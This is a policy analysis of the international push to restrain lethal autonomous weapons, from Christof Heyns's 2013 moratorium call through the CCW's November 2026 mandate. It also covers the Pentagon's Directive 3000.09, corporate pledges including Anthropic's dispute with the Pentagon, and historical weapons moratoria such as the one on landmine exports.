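Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wanted governments to decide about autonomous weapons before their armies had any, whereas police already had facial recognition when the calls to halt it came. In his April 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, he asked each state to declare its own moratorium and governments to agree on a framework for the weapons. Hardly any government supported the moratorium. Talks about a framework began in 2014 and are still going on.

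### Why Heyns wanted a halt first

Heyns took his main argument from David Collingridge's 1980 book on the social control of technology. Before a technology exists, people know too little about its risks to write good rules for it. Once it is in use they know more, but by then its owners and sellers have an interest in blocking the rules. With weapons, there is also the danger of an arms race if only some states have them. Heyns thought 2013 might be the best chance to regulate autonomous weapons.

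Governments able to build autonomous weapons said they had no plans to use them. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur who called for the moratoria, doubted that this would last, because armies had at first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and ruled out attacking with them, but later changed their minds. He also worried that if officials assumed autonomous weapons would be important, they would fund them, and the assumption might come true.

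Heyns asked for a pause rather than a ban, to give states time to work out whether machines could obey the laws of war, which he treated as an open question. Human Rights Watch, the US-based campaign group, wanted a ban because it thought they never could. Others argued that robots might save lives, since they do not panic, take revenge or rape, and can wait for an enemy to fire first. Heyns accepted parts of both arguments. He doubted that a machine could recognise a soldier trying to surrender, or weigh likely civilian deaths against the military value of a target. But he thought it might obey the law in simple conditions, for example if it only returned fire on a traditional battlefield.

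Better engineering would not remove all of Heyns's objections. If a robot killed someone unlawfully, its programmer, its manufacturer and the commander who sent it might each have a good defence, so nobody would be responsible. It might also be wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill a person, even if machines killed fewer people than soldiers. Heyns wrote that if it was wrong, no other consideration could justify using the weapons. Until states settled this, he wanted anyone hoping to deploy them to prove that particular uses were acceptable.

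Heyns proposed that states halt everything from testing to use while a panel of lawyers, roboticists, soldiers, philosophers and others drew up the framework that could end the moratoria. The panel would publish its report within a year. He wanted the halt to keep anyone from taking steps during the talks that would be hard to undo.

The moratorium's scope was less clear than its timetable. Heyns listed weapons in service that had some autonomy, including an American ship's gun that automatically tracks and fires at incoming missiles and an Israeli weapon that finds and attacks radar transmitters, but he wrote that no one had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. The American delegate told the Council that some existing weapons did meet his definition, such as the Aegis and Patriot missile defences, which can operate autonomously under human supervision. By that reading, a moratorium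 on use would have required the United States to stop using an autonomous mode it had relied on for decades.

### The debate of 30 May 2013

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that includes Human Rights Watch, launched in London in April 2013, days before Heyns's report was published. Its members had advised Heyns while he was writing, so the UN call and the campaign were not independent. After the report was published, they sent letters in 14 countries asking governments to endorse his recommendations, including the moratorium.

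About two dozen states spoke when Heyns presented the report on 30 May, in the first debate on the subject in any intergovernmental body. *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (Wareham, 2013), by the campaign's coordinator, reproduces the statements as delivered. The table gives the positions of the 19 states whose national statements she transcribed.

| State | On a moratorium or ban | What it wanted next |
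|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Mentioned the moratorium without endorsing it | Advice on further ways to regulate use |
| Austria | No position | Discussion by experts, but outside the Council |
| Brazil | No position | An expert panel, and possibly rules under the CCW |
| China | No position | More study |
| Cuba | Supported a moratorium | An international conference to set laws |
| Egypt | No position | More study |
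| France | No position, but said it did not intend to acquire the weapons | Discussion in the CCW |
| Germany | No position | More openness about new weapons |
| Indonesia | No position | A broader approach, with democratic control of armed forces |
| Iran | Shared Heyns's concerns and recommendations, but wanted them studied | Action against American drone attacks |
| Mexico | No position | Legal accountability for developing and using weapons |
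| Morocco | No position | Discussion leading to a code of conduct |
| Pakistan | Wanted a ban on use | Restrictions as early as possible |
| Russia | No position | Openness about weapons development |
| Sierra Leone | Supported a moratorium | An expert panel |
| Sweden | No position | A Council resolution in 2014 |
| Switzerland | No position | An expert panel, soon |
| United Kingdom | Opposed a ban | Discussion in another forum |
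| United States | No position | Discussion in a forum on the laws of war |

Only Sierra Leone and Cuba clearly backed the moratorium, and Cuba seems to have decided late, because its written statement did not mention one. Neither country was likely to build autonomous weapons. Pakistan thought national moratoria too weak and wanted a ban like the one on blinding laser weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Speaking for the 56 states of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, Pakistan also asked Heyns whether a moratorium would be sufficient, but did not take a position on the group's behalf.

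The military powers were more cautious. Britain said that existing law was enough and that it would not support a ban. France came closest to promising restraint, saying that it had no robots able to fire independently and did not intend to acquire any. But that was a statement of intent, which did not mention testing or research or set conditions for changing the policy.

Several governments objected less to the idea of a moratorium than to discussing it in the Human Rights Council. The European Union, Britain and the United States all said that the subject belonged elsewhere, and Brazil and France named the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They had a reasonable case, since the laws of war govern weapons and the Council's expertise is in human rights. But the Council can pass a resolution by majority vote, whereas moving the subject to the CCW allowed any one opponent to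 block a decision.

Sweden, which usually drafts the Council's resolutions on unlawful killings, told the meeting that it would present one in 2014. The campaign hoped it would include Heyns's recommendations. There is no record that the Council ever asked states to declare moratoria, or that any state declared one in response to Heyns. On the outcome scale, the moratorium got no further than endorsement in words by two governments.

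Heyns had more success in starting a discussion. In November 2013, less than six months after the debate, the CCW's member states agreed to hold a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons the next year. The debate explains the timing better than any other event, though the campaign was lobbying the same diplomats and deserves part of the credit.

### How one state can stop 128

The CCW is a framework treaty from 1980. Its rules on particular weapons are in five separate protocols, and the 128 states that have joined decide by consensus whether to add another. A proposal passes if no state objects, even if some dislike it. A state that objects can block the decision or, more often, let it through in return for weaker wording.

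The rule has defenders. In September 2026, Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject and said it wanted to keep the broad agreement behind the latest text. Britain's argument has some force, because a protocol that the main military powers reject would not restrain the armies most likely to use the weapons. But the rule also means that the convention rarely produces new law. States adopted its most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, in 2003.

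Experts met informally from 2014, and a formal group open to all member states took over in 2017. In 2019 the states endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Most restated existing duties, and none required a government to stop anything. At the review conference of December 2021, many states asked for a mandate to negotiate new rules. Russia and the United States were among those that refused, and the conference agreed only to continue the talks.

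Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The resolution expressed urgency and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, but it did not call for a moratorium. On 29 October 2026 an Assembly committee voted on a stronger text, which urged the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 states voted for the text, nine abstained, and only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution.

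Those votes could put pressure on the CCW but not change its rules. In 2023 its members gave the expert group the new task of drawing up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Governments that wanted a treaty and those that wanted voluntary guidelines could both accept this wording. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a draft and revised it through 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Support for starting negotiations on the basis of that draft grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to a count by the campaign's monitoring project, Automated Decision Research (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

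### The text of 4 September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The agreed elements include a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control so that their use complies with the law, and measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. In den Bosch called this a "monumental result", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Agreeing on a definition was real progress for a group that had worked on the subject since 2017.

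The text was also weaker than most members wanted. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also criticized what the report left out, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

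The definition may not settle much. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, causing death, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated with the weapon. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari's post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, argues that the new wording is much looser. Modern armies link many sensors and computers, and any of them might supply the data for an attack. Read literally, the definition could make each one part of an autonomous weapon, and governments might then have to review its legality as they would a new weapon's. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. If In den Bosch and Sari can read it so differently, states negotiating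 binding rules are likely to reopen the question.

### The review conference of November 2026

The next decision was up to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for binding rules by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. In a video message, he urged delegates to negotiate a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

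Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year, according to Løvold (2026), *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. They left the prohibitions for the negotiators to decide, perhaps to give opponents less to object to. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower version with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028.

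Russia wanted much less. In September it had asked that the expert group "remain a forum for discussions". It saw no convincing reason for new prohibitions, thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. In 2013, by contrast, the Russian delegate had warned the Human Rights Council that such machines could undermine the international legal order. Russia also said that discussing the weapons anywhere except the CCW, where it can block decisions, would be "counterproductive".

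The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, as the legal news service Jurist reported. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as a third opponent. China's position was less clear. In September it said it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate everyone could accept.

The conference began badly, with a dispute over the rights of observers. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia held up the opening day. Delegates then spent the week bargaining over one sentence, the mandate for the next two years. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafts as they changed:

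| When | What the draft mandate asked for |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiations on a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as a possible substitute for "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol" |
| Friday, afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
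| Saturday, about 2:00 | States to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | States to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two o'clock the majority had given up the commitment to a binding treaty. Russia still reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the CCW's full title refers to prohibitions or restrictions on the use of certain weapons. Both expressions had been removed by half past three. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so his account of motives deserves some caution, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome.

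A mandate to "elaborate" commits states to less than a mandate to "negotiate" would. The expert group will draft a text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The member states will also make that decision by consensus, so the governments that kept a treaty out of the mandate can block one again.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, and his foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described it as a glass half full or half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Campaigners were angrier. Beatrice Fihn, who spoke for Stop Killer Robots in the 2013 debate and later founded Lex International, said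 the decision was "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue "elsewhere", which could mean the General Assembly or a separate conference of willing states like the one that produced the 1997 landmine treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing published before the conference, also describes a little-used route inside the CCW. Under Article 8, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of members agree, the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it.

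That majority is 65 states, and the campaign counted 66 CCW members that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. If all 66 voted for such a conference, the opponents could not prevent it. But a government willing to negotiate alongside Russia and the United States may not want to do so against their wishes, and if just two of the 66 withheld their support, the proposal would fall short of a majority.

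### Did asking for a treaty help the campaign?

Stop Killer Robots never treated the moratorium as its main goal. In 2013 it told the Human Rights Council that Heyns's recommendations were a first step towards an international ban. Its August 2026 briefing asked states to launch negotiations within the year, finish them in one more year, and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It did not ask for a moratorium in the meantime.

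Two governments backed the moratorium in 2013, while the demand for a treaty drew far more support, with the campaign counting 130 states in favour of a binding instrument by 2026. A treaty is easier to support because it would also bind a state's rivals, and because agreeing to negotiate one places no limits on a state unless the negotiations succeed. A national moratorium would have required a government to restrain its own forces at once while others carried on. The 130 states have therefore promised less than the number suggests. Even the 163 votes in the General Assembly committee were for talks on "an instrument", which need not be binding.

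The campaign failed to secure any restraint during the talks. Heyns had wanted a halt because discussions take time. Without one, delay suits the states that are developing the weapons, and the consensus rule lets those states cause the delay. If they had been observing moratoria since 2013, slow talks would have held up their own programmes, giving them a reason to finish the talks. Stop Killer Robots now says that autonomous weapons are reaching the battlefield, for instance in Ukraine. ABC News, citing activists, more cautiously reports a few uses in war zones but no widespread deployment.

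Heyns's moratoria also had a practical advantage over a treaty, because a single government or parliament could have adopted one on its own. A coalition with members in many countries could have kept pressing for them while diplomats talked in Geneva. France would have been an obvious place to try, because it had already said it did not intend to acquire autonomous weapons. Campaigners could have asked it to put that into a written policy with a stated condition for ending it.

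Still, the loss was probably modest. The United States had its own directive on autonomous weapons and showed no interest in going further, Britain thought existing law sufficient, and neither Russia nor China endorsed a pause. Moratoria in states like Sierra Leone would not have slowed their programmes. The subject's move to the CCW probably hurt the campaign more, and that was largely the governments' choice. Campaigners could have pushed for another forum sooner, especially after the 2021 conference failed, but they would have had to persuade states that were reluctant to negotiate without the major powers.

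A demand for a treaty also has no obvious end point if the talks fail. The experts' text of September 2026 would not have met Heyns's condition for ending a moratorium, because its drafters avoided saying what kind of instrument it was for. A state that had adopted a moratorium in 2013 would still be waiting to end it, and under the new mandate would be waiting until at least 2028.

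## Did any military or company hold back autonomous weapons?

No state responded to Heyns by adopting a moratorium, but the United States already had a policy that he thought came close to one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued that policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, five months before Heyns reported. The Pentagon replaced the directive with a revised version in January 2023.

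### How the American review works

The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as Heyns did. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as one particular formation of tanks, but a drone that searches an area for any tank of a given model and destroys it is autonomous.

The review in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) works as follows:

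1. Officials check whether the weapon is exempt. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The other exemptions are for defences that fire at objects such as incoming missiles while an operator supervises, whether they protect bases, crewed vehicles or drones.
2. Before formal development, three senior officials examine the design: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will keep to the area and time its commander intended, and will break off or ask for instructions if it can't.
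3. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research chief and the three officials review it again. By now there must be realistic tests, trained operators, clear ways to switch functions off and a completed legal review.
4. If the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, it goes through both reviews again.

A refusal at either stage stops the weapon. In cases of "urgent military need", however, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews.

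Heyns called the Pentagon's directive a form of moratorium because it barred the department from developing or fielding autonomous weapons unless it followed the directive's procedures. He praised the directive and hoped it would help win support for moratoria elsewhere. His reading was generous, because a moratorium holds everyone back until a common condition is met, such as an international framework, whereas the directive lets each weapon go ahead as soon as three officials approve it, and those officials work for the department that wants the weapon. Early research and prototyping come before the first review, and the definition of fielding excludes tests and experiments, although Heyns had wanted testing to stop.

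Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, told C4ISRNET that it was a process for reviewing weapons and did not settle the Pentagon's overall policy on autonomy (*When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?*). An article in Lawfare said that many people inside and outside the Pentagon wrongly believed the directive banned certain weapons.

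The Pentagon's review also doesn't seem to have stopped any weapon. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. The publication reasoned that either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to need review, or the Pentagon had waived the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that in January 2023 an official would not tell campaigners whether any weapon had been through it since. DefenseScoop asked that autumn and was not told either, according to *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

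The directive may still have had some effect, because an officer who wrongly believed that it banned autonomous weapons, or who dreaded two rounds of senior approval, would be less likely to propose one. But the Pentagon had its own reasons for caution. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that commanders did not mean to hit. Any army wants to avoid those, regardless of what the UN asks.

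### The rewrite and the new command

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that he gave it 90 days and required annual reviews afterwards. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version was public by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

The order did not itself loosen the rules, but other decisions suggest that the Pentagon is leaning toward loosening them. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* that Senator Ruben Gallego had asked how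 the revised policy would guard against the dangers of autonomous weapons. In his letter, Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff working on how to prevent civilian harm.

Congress may take part of the decision away from the president. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the existing review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses, require that operators be able to stop a weapon, and bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the bill is not a moratorium. But if it became law, a future administration would need a vote in Congress to abolish the review. The House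 committee's version would extend the directive to software that plans missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Neither version had become law by early December.

The law already requires the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver of the directive, with the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Congress should therefore learn of new waivers, although the public may not.

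On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It is meant to put the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and get cheap uncrewed weapons to troops quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) describes a plan to name a commander by 7 January and begin operations by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress did not act.

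The new command doesn't abolish the review, and many of its drones will have human pilots. But the Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal 2027 was about $54 billion. Spending on that scale could soon bring many cases to a review that may never have handled one, and the officials running it would be under pressure to approve the weapons or waive the requirement.

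### Have weapons already chosen their own targets?

The best-known claim that autonomous weapons have been used in combat comes from Libya. In a report published in 2021, a UN panel of experts wrote that forces allied to the Tripoli government had attacked retreating troops in 2020 with drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives. According to the panel, these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. But the panel did not describe any attack in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target, or report that one had killed anyone that way. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator had to approve each strike. The report is reasonable evidence that the Kargu-2 reached Libya, but weak evidence about how it worked there.

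There is far more evidence from Ukraine, but it mostly concerns lesser forms of autonomy. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Drones routinely use software to recognise targets or help them navigate. Typically, a pilot picks out a vehicle and the software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming would cut the pilot's link. Under the American directive, that drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target.

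The strongest candidate for full autonomy is a Russian drone, the V2U. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. CSIS also calls it fully autonomous, but its analysts write in one place that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These claims may differ partly because end-to-end autonomy is a stricter standard, under which the drone also plans its route and chooses how to strike. A weapon could fail that standard and still meet the directive's definition. It is therefore plausible, perhaps likely, that Russia has used a weapon that meets the definition, but the public evidence doesn't show how often a V2U has attacked something that no person had chosen.

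Israel's Harpy, a radar-attacking weapon that Heyns listed as already in service, fits the definition quite well. It predates the debate and targets a signal that civilians rarely emit. The more recent controversy is about software that proposes targets for people to approve. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name. Israel's military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

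If +972's account is right, humans had very little part in the decision, but Lavender was not an autonomous weapon as the directive defines the term. Critics of American targeting software raised a similar worry at a Washington hearing (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). CSIS wants the definition to cover any software that selects targets and directs force against them without a human operator, so that such software would also go through review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update.

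There is little sign that any of the armies fighting these wars held back on principle. CSIS counts three to six people behind each small attack drone that hits a target, including a pilot, a sensor operator and an engineer. Drones also drift off course or crash when they lose their link. An army short of soldiers has good reason to automate those jobs, and people still choose most targets probably because the software isn't yet good enough.

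### Would autonomy make attacks more precise?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they could protect civilians better than soldiers do, partly because sensors can detect things that a frightened soldier misses. Heyns reported a stronger argument, that armies might be obliged to use robots if robots could follow the laws of war better than people, much as some human rights groups think armies that have guided bombs should use them. A robot could also record its actions, which would help investigators.

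This argument is right about some targets. A machine that shoots down missiles over a ship can be faster and more accurate than any crew, and it is unlikely to mistake a civilian for a missile, which is also why the American directive exempts such defences. The argument is harder to apply to people, because a weapon can accurately hit the wrong person. Better aim doesn't determine who counts as a fighter, which may depend on what someone is doing and why.

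Heyns also replied that governments that risked none of their own soldiers might go to war more often, so total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. He doubted that human supervision would catch many errors. A robot may decide in nanoseconds, using information that its supervisor can't see, in which case the supervisor can't override it in practice. This objection applies even to the defensive weapons that the directive exempts, though it matters less when the target is a missile.

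Testing is the main way to find out whether a weapon is precise enough, and the Pentagon has weakened its own case on this point. Its 2026 budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. In October 2026 GAO, the congressional audit office, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and NPR noted that some of the ten were at an early stage. But the precision argument needs evidence that a machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, and the Pentagon's testing office and its procedures for AI projects would have to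 produce that evidence.

### What researchers and companies promised

Companies and researchers, unlike armies, did make promises about autonomous weapons after 2013.

| Date | Who | What they promised or asked for | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian robot maker | Not to make armed robots that take humans out of the decision | Other work for military customers |
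| July 2015 | Thousands of AI and robotics researchers, in an open letter | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | The signatories' own work |
| June 2018 | Google | Not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people | Other military work |
| July 2018 | More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals | Not to take part in or support making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons | Weapons that a person directs |
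| October 2022 | Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers, including Clearpath | Not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so | Purpose-built military robots |

Clearpath is the best evidence that the campaign had influence. It addressed its 2014 letter to the people campaigning against killer robots and said it supported them. But it was a small company that had not been selling such weapons, so its promise meant giving up possible future contracts, not existing ones.

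The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, organised both the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge. The 2015 letter asked governments to act but committed nobody to anything. One of the signatories' arguments was that autonomous weapons would cause a public backlash against AI as a whole. Signatories of the 2018 pledge went further and promised to take no part in the work themselves. But the large arms manufacturers, which governments would ask to build the weapons, did not sign.

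Reputation also explains the robot makers' statement in 2022. People had been attaching weapons to commercial robots, and the companies wrote that this would damage public trust in the technology. Boston Dynamics wanted to sell walking robots to factories and building sites, and a reputation for armed robots would make that harder. The companies added that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

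In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons. The pressure came from its own staff and concerned a specific contract, much as Amazon's critics addressed that company directly over facial recognition. The UN talks on autonomous weapons played a minor part at most.

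Maven continued without Google. It grew into a targeting system built largely by another American company, Palantir, and in March 2026 the Pentagon made it the core of its plan to link the military services' command networks, according to CSIS.

In February 2025, less than seven years after making its promise, Google removed the passage on weapons from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained in a blog post that there was global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead in developing it. Hassabis had also signed the 2018 pledge. Removing the passage didn't break that pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons, but it left Google with no published rule against building weapons. As with the police moratoria, the company that made the promise could change it, and Google had never said what would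 have to happen before it did.

### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 the US government refused to accept Anthropic's limits on military use of its AI models. The Pentagon had adopted a policy in January requiring AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was reportedly willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow mass surveillance within the United States or fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

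Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might "prove critical for our national defense" but that today's models were not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic's refusal to allow that use did not stop any known weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading AI model, inside an autonomous weapon.

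The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement, but it objected to a supplier setting the limits. That objection has some merit, because elected governments, unlike company executives, answer for how their armies fight. CSIS similarly argues that the military should own its command software so that a chief executive's decision can't disrupt it. The counterargument is that any seller may refuse to sell for a purpose it thinks unsafe, and that the government remained free to buy elsewhere.

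The government went much further than buying from other companies, and the Arms Control Association called its actions in February and March "unprecedented". On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it heard the case.

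OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February order. It accepted all lawful uses and said it had kept limits similar to Anthropic's. The contract wording it published barred the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. That limit is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends partly on policy that the Pentagon can change. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them, and the Pentagon is now under orders to rewrite it.

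Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, as Amodei stated it, would also no longer apply if models became reliable enough, and the company itself would judge when they had. Heyns's moral objection to letting machines decide to kill would remain.

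## Which nonbinding moratoria on weapons have held?

The CCW's members still have no binding rules on autonomous weapons, but governments have halted other weapons activities without waiting for a treaty. In the early 1990s the Soviet Union and the United States stopped nuclear test explosions, and a growing number of countries stopped exporting anti-personnel landmines. In 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests. Each halt began with a government voluntarily giving up its own activity and later asking other states to do the same. Heyns and Kaye had no weapons or spyware to give up, so they could only ask governments to act.

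All three halts lasted for years, but that alone doesn't show that they restrained anyone. A government is most likely to stop first when it already has what it wanted from an activity. The behaviour of states with more to lose is a better test.

| Activity | Who stopped first | Request to other states | How outsiders can detect a breach | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting anti-personnel mines | United States, by law, 1992 | General Assembly resolution, 1993 | Finding the mines and tracing their makers | Banned by treaty for about 160 states; five have left the treaty since 2025 |
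| Nuclear test explosions | Soviet Union, 1991; United States, 1992 | Test-ban treaty, 1996, not in force | A worldwide network of monitoring stations | No confirmed test since 2017; the US accuses Russia and China of small ones |
| Destroying satellites with missiles fired from Earth | United States, by pledge, 2022 | American invitation; General Assembly resolution, 2022 | Tracking the debris | About three dozen states have pledged, but not Russia, China or India |

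### Exports of anti-personnel mines

In October 1992 the US Congress halted American exports of anti-personnel mines for a year, and it later extended the halt several times. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution, proposed by the United States, calling on other states to adopt export moratoria. The United States had already stopped its own exports by law when it asked other states to do the same.

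Dozens of states announced moratoria over the next few years, including France, Italy, Israel and South Korea. The resolution covered only mines that posed grave dangers to civilians, so governments could keep selling types they considered safer. Russia's moratorium, announced in 1994, applied only to mines that detectors could not find or that did not self-destruct.

The United States gave up little by halting mine exports. It had exported many mines during the Vietnam War era but sold few in the decade before 1992, and the law still let its own forces keep and use them. Italy gave up more, because its companies had been among the world's largest exporters in the 1980s. But Italy also had a growing campaign against mines at home, so the General Assembly's call was probably only part of the reason it stopped exporting them.

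A treaty soon replaced most of these moratoria. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed the ban on anti-personnel mines in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. The treaty forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. The export moratoria probably helped, since governments that had already stopped selling mines had no trade to protect in the negotiations. But the United States, which had started the export halt, refused to join, largely because it wanted to keep using mines in Korea. Russia and China also stayed out, so only national policies limited exports from these three countries.

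Breaches of an export halt are hard to prove. Deminers can often tell who made a mine, but not when it was sold or how many countries it passed through, and a mine from an old stockpile looks much like a recent import. Treaty members must report on their stockpiles each year, but no permanent inspectorate checks the reports. Much of the scrutiny comes from Landmine Monitor, an annual survey that campaigners produce.

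The United States, which started the halt, departed from it in November 2024, when the Biden administration approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. American officials said these mines became inert when their batteries ran down, so they were less dangerous to civilians after the war than older types. That may be true, but the 1992 law made no such distinction, and Ukraine belonged to a treaty that forbade it to acquire any anti-personnel mines.

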